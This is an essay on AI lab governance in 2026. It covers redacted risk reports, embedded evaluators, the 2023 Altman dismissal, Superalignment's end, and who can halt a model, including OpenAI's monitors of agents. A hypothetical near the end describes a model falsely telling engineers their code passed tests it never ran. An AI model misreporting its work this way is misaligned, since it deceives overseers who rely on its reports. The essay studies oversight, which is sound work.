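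Anthropic had already been vague about this in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that month's risk report. In public, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's best guess, but few readers would have inferred that the guess was so close to two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." A company preparing to sell shares has commercial reasons to choose such words carefully, and outsiders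 can't tell how much those reasons mattered.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might be misaligned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In the autumn, METR was studying how Anthropic improves its models. That is the company's most valuable secret, so an evaluator should expect redactions to cause the most trouble on this subject.

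Even a heavily restricted reviewer can get a company to correct itself. METR (2026) issued two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, the second to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Congress could also read the pages missing from that text, and Thezvi supports a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic to see the full report. Legislators leak too, but a closed hearing would let people with power over the company judge the evidence without giving it to every rival.

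### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, a month into METR's review, Amodei called on AI companies to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish stressed that METR's review was separate and had begun well before this. In the review, METR asked for data on one agreed subject over eleven weeks, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company, can notice things they didn't know to ask about, and has much stronger rights to publish.

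Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Their concern is reasonable, since a firm that earns far more from selling a lab's products than from inspecting the lab has an obvious reason to soften its criticism.

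METR, which relies on donations, looks better in this respect. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, by mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. METR was so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

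OpenAI had tried a small version in the summer, when it admitted one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research for three weeks to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI gives each evaluator only what it thinks the assessment needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord that it and other companies had signed at the White House in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

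| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, accompanied on site and using OpenAI's devices | Broad summary only; they couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| METR's acceleration review at Anthropic, August to October | Requested data and interviews, without unrestricted use of internal systems | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
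| METR embedded at Anthropic, by mid-October | Six researchers with close to employee-level access | Anthropic can't block publication, but can request removals in narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture; METR can explain and dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | A team of six for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

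Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it weakens the evaluator when an employee knows about a problem that nobody has written down.

METR's embedded team has much better terms than its autumn review did. Those terms might have let METR publish more of the evidence on acceleration, since a figure for algorithmic efficiency isn't obviously a detail of model architecture. That depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories, and nobody outside has yet seen a serious disagreement over them.

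Six people also can't read everything a frontier lab produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that large banks get teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas a lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably choose not to renew the arrangement.

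The labs worry that evaluators might take what they learn to a rival, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. The fear is reasonable, especially now that METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the labs' own employees are a much larger source of the same risk.

### From publishing to secrecy

AI labs used to publish most of the kinds of information they now keep secret. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to encourage their researchers to publish. Its 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce publication, and when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind was slower to restrict publication. The Financial Times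 reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers for six months and had made its approval process stricter.

The change brought the labs closer to what Yudkowsky wanted, though they made it largely for commercial reasons. A company that keeps secrets to make money will guard a profitable training method, but it may also hide an embarrassing safety result or announce a dangerous capability because customers would pay for it.

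Labs share information unevenly among their own staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in the open office. Anthropic has been moving its most sensitive research into restricted environments, but its informal Slack polls suggest that knowledge of a new model's abilities still spreads fairly freely among the staff who use it. This is probably sensible, because employees who know what a model can do are more likely to notice that something is wrong, and most of them don't need to know how it was trained.

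The leading labs seem to be past "token" closure on Yudkowsky's scale, since nobody now has to apologise for keeping a result secret. They probably fall short of "adequate" closure, which requires a strict need-to-know rule. An outsider can't be sure, because a lab with excellent closure would not publish the details.

Labs lose some of this secrecy when staff move between them. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei and McCandlish, founded Anthropic in 2021, and in mid-2025 Meta hired at least seven OpenAI researchers within a few weeks. California refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids departing employees to take documents or use secrets at their new job, but they may use their general skill and experience. A court would find it hard to decide whether a researcher's sense that one approach is hopeless counts as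 a secret.

Suppose 50 people know an important idea and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of moving to a rival in a given year. The chance that at least one moves is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If only ten people know it, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. Not everyone who moves would reveal the idea, but a lab that wants to keep it secret for a year has to share it with very few people.

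Stricter contracts would slow the movement of staff between labs. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff in Britain to stay out of the industry for up to a year after leaving. This protects ideas better than a non-disparagement clause does and leaves people free to criticise. But it also makes resigning harder, and resignation may be the only protest left to a researcher who has lost an argument about safety.

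Because employees can change jobs easily, a lab's secrets are probably safer from the public than from its competitors. A rival can hire someone who knows roughly what is in METR's redacted pages, but legislators and independent scientists generally have to wait for the company to decide what to disclose.

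## OpenAI in 2023 and 2024: the dismissal of Altman and the end of Superalignment

Threatening to resign can be a powerful protest if enough people do it at once. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him five days later after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. In May 2024, the two leaders of Superalignment, the company's best-known safety team, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Neither the board's legal power nor the public promise the safety team had relied on was enough to prevent these outcomes.

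### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit, while the nonprofit's board kept control of both. The directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, so they could lawfully make decisions that cost investors money. Nobody outside the board could vote them out, because the nonprofit had no shareholders and the board chose its own members. Microsoft had no seat on the board, though it had reportedly committed about $13 billion.

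By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of these three held equity in OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this required its leaders to keep the board informed.

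Much of what outsiders know about the crisis comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which several people involved testified under oath. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. He also runs a rival AI company, and his lawyers tried to portray Altman as deceptive. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late (Fortune, 2026), so it never ruled on the merits.

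### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions reports of three more departures, including that of the director of research. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning and later called the episode "amateur city" (quoted in Courthouse News).

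OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever recalled this exchange in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, later posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He also recalled that the board discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were more receptive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

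Microsoft was preparing for OpenAI to collapse. By Saturday, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for OpenAI's departing staff, according to California Insider's account of documents from the trial. Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

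On Monday employees published a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that otherwise they might follow him to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board.

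### What the directors held against Altman

In video testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner attributed the dismissal to concerns about Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight and his "manipulation of board processes", and to complaints from two of his senior managers. She also testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to Daily Journal. Murati similarly accused Altman in recorded testimony of telling one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

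Sutskever set out the accusations in a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. It began by alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to stop the board's discussions.

The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and that he had believed what she told him and had not checked it. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether a model needed a safety review. Sutskever had never asked the colleague, and he conceded that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

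The accounts of Toner, Murati and Sutskever are not fully independent, because much of Sutskever's came from Murati. But Sutskever said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, and he had no obvious financial reason to damage OpenAI. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that Sutskever valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion.

Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, criticised how the board handled his removal, and called the episode an "incredible betrayal".

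The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the old board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. Altman then rejoined the board.

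Both sides can find support in this summary, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable, according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

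### How far safety was the reason

WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. Shear, who was chief executive for about two days, had already written that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. There is very little evidence for the story, popular at the time, that the directors had acted to stop a dangerous breakthrough.

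The directors' complaints did involve safety indirectly. According to Courthouse News, McCauley testified that Altman had once told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the company's deployment safety board, which reviews models, when only one had. Fortune (2025) relays reporting by the journalist Karen Hao that Murati and Sutskever doubted in 2023 that Altman should lead the company to AGI. Sutskever said at the trial that he had worried that Altman's behaviour did not help maintain a safe environment for developing AI.

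The testimony and the review can both be right. A board learns from its chief executive whether a model has passed its safety checks. If it can't believe him, it can't oversee safety, even if every model so far has been harmless. On this reading, the directors dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him, and trust mattered so much largely because the company was trying to build AGI. They did not claim that any particular model was too dangerous to release.

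### How a lawful decision came undone

The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it had not made sure that someone else could run the company the next morning or that the staff would keep working there. Murati had supplied most of the evidence, yet she didn't defend the decision once she was in charge. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Once the employees could all move to Microsoft, the directors legally controlled a company that might soon have almost no staff.

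The letter may have made Altman look more popular than he was, because even employees who distrusted him had good reasons to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety (according to a trial report republished by Sarkari Forms). Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and investors were unlikely to pay that price for a company without Altman or most of its researchers.

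Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable. An employee who resigns in protest normally gives up a salary, a team and access to rare computing equipment. Microsoft could replace all of these, since it already ran the data centres OpenAI used and had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. Nadella said of OpenAI at the time, "We are below them, above them, around them". According to The American Bazaar, he later testified that he had been trying to reassure customers. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, while a lawyer for Musk called Microsoft instrumental in it. The offer put pressure on the board whether or not Nadella demanded the reinstatement.

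It also deprived the directors of their last resort, which was to let OpenAI be destroyed. Toner may have been right that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission, if the alternative was an untrustworthy leader building AGI. But if the same people could rebuild the same models at Microsoft, destroying OpenAI would only have moved the work to a company with an ordinary duty to its shareholders. The rule against equity had kept the outside directors free of financial pressure, but it didn't remove that pressure from the employees they depended on, or from a company that couldn't operate without its largest investor's computers.

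Poor communication made this worse. The directors gave the public no example of what Altman had done, and Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them either. They planned in secret because Sutskever expected Altman to stop them if he found out, but this left nobody outside the board ready to defend the decision when the news broke. The directors also had only secondhand evidence for some of the accusations, so they may have had less to publish than they needed.

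Boards dismiss chief executives fairly often, and most of the dismissals last. OpenAI's board might have succeeded too if the directors had verified the memo, found a successor who supported them and warned Microsoft. They would still have had to persuade hundreds of people who had no legal say in the decision.

### The argument that the reversal was good governance

There is a reasonable case that the system worked, because staff and investors stopped a small group from wrecking a valuable organisation. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors acted on accusations that nobody had properly tested, and gave Altman no hearing. Employees knew him and the company better than three part-time directors did, so on this view their near-unanimous protest was evidence that the board had made a mistake. The nonprofit also kept its legal control,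 and the new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest rules and set up an anonymous hotline for staff to report problems.

The order of events counts against this. The board agreed to take Altman back on 21 November, before anyone had established whether the accusations were true. It didn't retain WilmerHale until 8 December, so the reversal can't have been a response to the investigation's findings. Nadella's offer and the employees' letter would have worked just as well if the board had handled the dismissal carefully and everything the memo alleged had been true. The hotline may help the next board learn of problems earlier, but it wouldn't prevent another mass threat to leave.

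The dismissal may well have been a mistake, and the board prepared it badly. It would have been better to suspend Altman, investigate for a few weeks, hear his side and then decide. But that would have required the staff and Microsoft to wait. A board that can act only with their agreement does not have a binding decision right, because the people it is supposed to constrain can set its decisions aside.

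### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team four months before the crisis, in July 2023. Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher, were to lead work on controlling AI systems far more capable than humans. In its announcement, OpenAI admitted it had no solution to this problem and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

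*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six sources who said the team never received anything close to that. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, routinely told it no. Murati and others took part in those decisions. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

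Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their equity, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Chips were scarce throughout the industry, so OpenAI may have refused other teams too. That could explain a shortage without bad faith, but a promised share is most useful when there isn't enough for everyone.

One source said that OpenAI never told the team how the 20 per cent would be calculated or when it would arrive. The 20 per cent might have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little until the fourth year. If the computing power secured by July 2023 came to 100 units and the team received three of them in its first year, that would be less than promised under the first two readings but could be consistent with the third.

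| Possible meaning of the promise | Units due in the first year | What three units would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 17 short |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 2 short |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1 | 2 more than due |

OpenAI could therefore have refused nearly every request in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. The promise also covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had then doubled every year, the full 20 per cent would have equalled 2.5 per cent of the total three years later.

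Nobody outside management could enforce the promise either. The executives who had made it also controlled the budget, and the team relied on Sutskever to argue for its share. Kahn's sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win such arguments. After the November crisis, he lost his board seat and never returned to work. Five of the sources thought access to chips got worse after the crisis, while one insisted that the trouble had existed from the beginning. If that source is right, the promise was never secure, and the failed dismissal only made it fail sooner.

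### The departures of May 2024

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, though people often treat the two resignations as a single protest. Leike wrote in a public thread, quoted by BTW Media, that he had argued with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities until they reached a breaking point. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by urging his former colleagues to change the company's culture, as Goldman (2024) reported.

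Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was then building over theoretical work on future ones. They did not explain what had happened to the 20 per cent.

OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of its research organisation. Holmes argued in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that this could be sensible, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people building a model have more chance to influence it than a separate group does. But dissolving the team removed the one budget that outsiders could have compared with OpenAI's promise of computing power. OpenAI could have moved the researchers and still reserved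 that computing power for their work.

By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher's estimate in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). That October, OpenAI disbanded another long-term safety team, AGI Readiness. Campbell, a former member, testified that about half of the team left the company instead of taking other jobs there.

These departures gave the researchers far less power than the threat to resign in November 2023 had given the whole staff. OpenAI could not have kept its products running without 700 of its employees, but it could go on releasing models after losing a few dozen safety researchers. To make a promise of computing power last, a safety team therefore needs more than the option of resigning. It would need a fixed amount of chip time each quarter, a record that someone outside management checks, and a person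 with the authority to act on a shortfall. OpenAI's board later gained a safety committee that can delay a release, which is a different power from making managers provide chips.

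## Who can formally stop a model in 2026

OpenAI's safety committee is one of several bodies that can, on paper, stop a model in 2026. OpenAI's directors also had their powers on paper when they dismissed Altman, so it helps to ask how a decision right would work in practice:

1. Who decides?
2. Does the right cover training, internal use, release, or all of them?
3. What evidence does the decision rest on?
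4. What happens if nobody decides?
5. Who can overrule the decision?
6. Who outside the company can enforce it?

People tend to overlook what happens if nobody decides. An undecided committee delays a launch that needs its approval, but lets through one that goes ahead unless it objects. It also matters who can overrule a decision, because a safety officer's decision may bind the engineers but doesn't bind a chief executive who can overrule it.

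### OpenAI's chief executive and the advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest published answers. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several parts of the company reads a report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes "all final decisions", including whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", or hold up a launch by withholding its opinion.

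OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who objected too often might not get a second term. The group still has some influence, because the chief executive would be overruling a written recommendation and employees can ask for a summary of it. But its role is only advisory. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group.

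OpenAI's framework covers release much better than internal use. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon is rated "High", and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before giving outsiders access. A model rated High for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. But for a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant, the framework specifically requires only strong security, even though this is the sort of internal use that could speed up AI research the most. A more general provision, which OpenAI describes as a potential response, would add a report on misalignment.

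OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to admit this publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. So a model that breaks the rules when a safety lead objects to it could comply a few days later because OpenAI has changed the rules.

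OpenAI added a much faster procedure in 2026. Automated monitors watch models as they work with tools, and staff receive the most serious alerts. If nobody can show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects the responsible team to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a system called Control Room can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order. This system makes stopping a job faster but doesn't determine who may order the stop.

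By November a model also needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This is an improvement for internal use, but the advisory group need not examine each result. OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the whole framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), so the division of powers set out in 2025 may not last.

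### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

The main check on OpenAI's chief executive comes from its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit). OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so both states' attorneys general reviewed the plan. They agreed not to oppose it in return for 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

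One concession lets the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", in wording reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. This is the strongest formal stopping power at any of the large labs. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. It doesn't have to prove that a model is "High" or "Critical", and the chief executive has no right to override it.

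The text expressly lets the committee halt only a model's release, so its power to intervene earlier is less clear. The committee may review how OpenAI develops its models, and someone could argue that its power to require safety measures includes stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from staff. In a dispute over internal use, the committee might have to rely on the full board, which under the *Preparedness Framework* can reverse any of management's decisions.

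The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the business's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions. A director could no longer defend a reckless release by pointing to the share price, but could still argue that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful companies if AGI is to benefit humanity. The mission is broad enough to make that argument hard to refute.

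The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the business's directors, as JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* explains. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that, within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the business's board. The nonprofit's other directors may all sit on both boards, so the same people could approve a plan on one board and oversee it on the other.

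The attorneys general can enforce these promises in court. Kathy Jennings of Delaware told Delaware Public Media (2025) that the two offices would monitor OpenAI every quarter and that she was "not shy" about suing. That threat gives the committee more outside support than the directors had in 2023. But the attorneys general don't approve models, and a quarterly review could easily miss a dispute that begins and ends within a week.

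### Anthropic's two signatures and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives decisions about training and release to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Both must be satisfied with the tests and safeguards, and they inform the board before going ahead. On a natural reading, either can block a release by refusing to approve it. Anthropic rewrote much of the policy in February 2026, including its promise to pause, but kept the officer's role.

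Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, who have both held the post, are two of Anthropic's seven founders. A founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee, so he is probably freer to say no, but he is less independent in other ways. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each as holding more than 242 million shares at the end of September. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which weakens the financial motive, but a founder in the post would still be judging the work of colleagues he has run the company with since it began.

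Above them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic intends to have five, with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and none of the powers described in the prospectus lets it stop a model. To halt a launch against management's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the board would then have to give the order. That process is better suited to changing the company's direction over a year than to stopping a launch within days.

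The Trust kept its power when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The prospectus also gives a company called Founder LLC a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so while all seven remain, any four can outvote all public investors combined.

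Anthropic's shares began trading in mid-November. The new shareholders can't force a launch by voting, because the founders hold a majority of the votes and the Trust picks most of the board. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes that the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules. But investors can still sell, and a falling share price affects thousands of employees who own shares.

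thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from its founders. A check on the founders is most useful if they stop being the people most committed to the mission, as a founder might argue they are now.

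Anthropic's directors also have a weaker duty than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They can lawfully choose safety over profit, and the prospectus warns investors that they might, but no rule forbids them from considering profit.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework leaves approval to "appropriate" corporate bodies, such as two councils at DeepMind and one at Google. If a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, one of these bodies must find the safety case adequate before general release, so the launch should wait if none has decided. But the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommends that DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who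 decides. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company with no safety trust or nonprofit above it.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so no internal body can bind him for long. The Institute credits Meta's framework with more detail on how the company identifies risks, but wants measurable thresholds and some way to audit compliance. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, so a test there could show that a model was dangerous without obliging anyone to act.

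| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or somebody he names, on the advisory group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together (2024 policy) | An "appropriate" council |
| Stages covered | Release, some internal use, and development of "Critical" models | Training and release; internal use less clearly | Release and some internal use |
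| Evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Capability tests and a safety case |
| If nobody decides | The chief executive can proceed without the advisory group; unresolved serious alerts stop the work after 30 minutes | Release waits for both approvals | General release of a model past a threshold waits |
| Who can overrule | The Safety and Security Committee on release; the board on anything | The board, most of which the Trust elects | Unclear, but probably Google's executives |
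| Outside enforcement | The Delaware and California attorneys general, under the restructuring agreements | No comparable agreement | No comparable agreement |

### An objection a week before launch

Suppose a company's engineers have used a new model for three weeks, and the company plans to release it in a week. The head of safety discovers that the model has been telling engineers their code passed tests that it never ran. She worries about what it has put into the company's systems and wants everyone to stop using it today. The launch worries her less because customers will get a restricted version.

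At OpenAI, a monitor might already have caught the model lying about tests. If it had raised an alert about a critical security boundary, the team would have had half an hour to clear the alert or stop. But lying about tests may not count as crossing one, so she takes her evidence to the Safety Advisory Group and asks for a fast-track review. On Wednesday the group recommends withdrawing the model from internal work. The chief executive decides the lies are a nuisance rather than a danger and lets the engineers carry on.

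She can then try to reach the Safety and Security Committee. If it meets by the weekend, it can stop Monday's release on its own authority. Withdrawing the model from the engineers is harder, because the committee would need to interpret its powers broadly or get the board to reverse the chief executive's decision. If neither body meets in time, internal use continues and the launch goes ahead.

At Anthropic, she would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If he agreed with her, he could stop the launch by withholding his approval, without waiting for a board meeting. This is quicker than OpenAI's route. But the model has already been in internal use for three weeks, and the policy is less clear about whether that use needs his approval to continue. He could argue that it does, and the chief executive could disagree.

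If the officer sided with the chief executive, she could report a possible breach of the policy and appeal to the board. The Trust could pressure the directors but probably couldn't replace them before Monday.

So at both companies she has a better chance of stopping the restricted version for customers than the unrestricted one her colleagues are using. The companies tied most of these rules to release because that is when a model reaches the public and the company becomes responsible for what customers do with it.

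### What the law adds

California's SB 53 would not stop the model either, because it doesn't let the state attorney general order the company to stop using a model. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by thezvi's figures, or about $1 million every eight minutes. SB 53 would protect the head of safety if she reported a serious danger to the attorney general.

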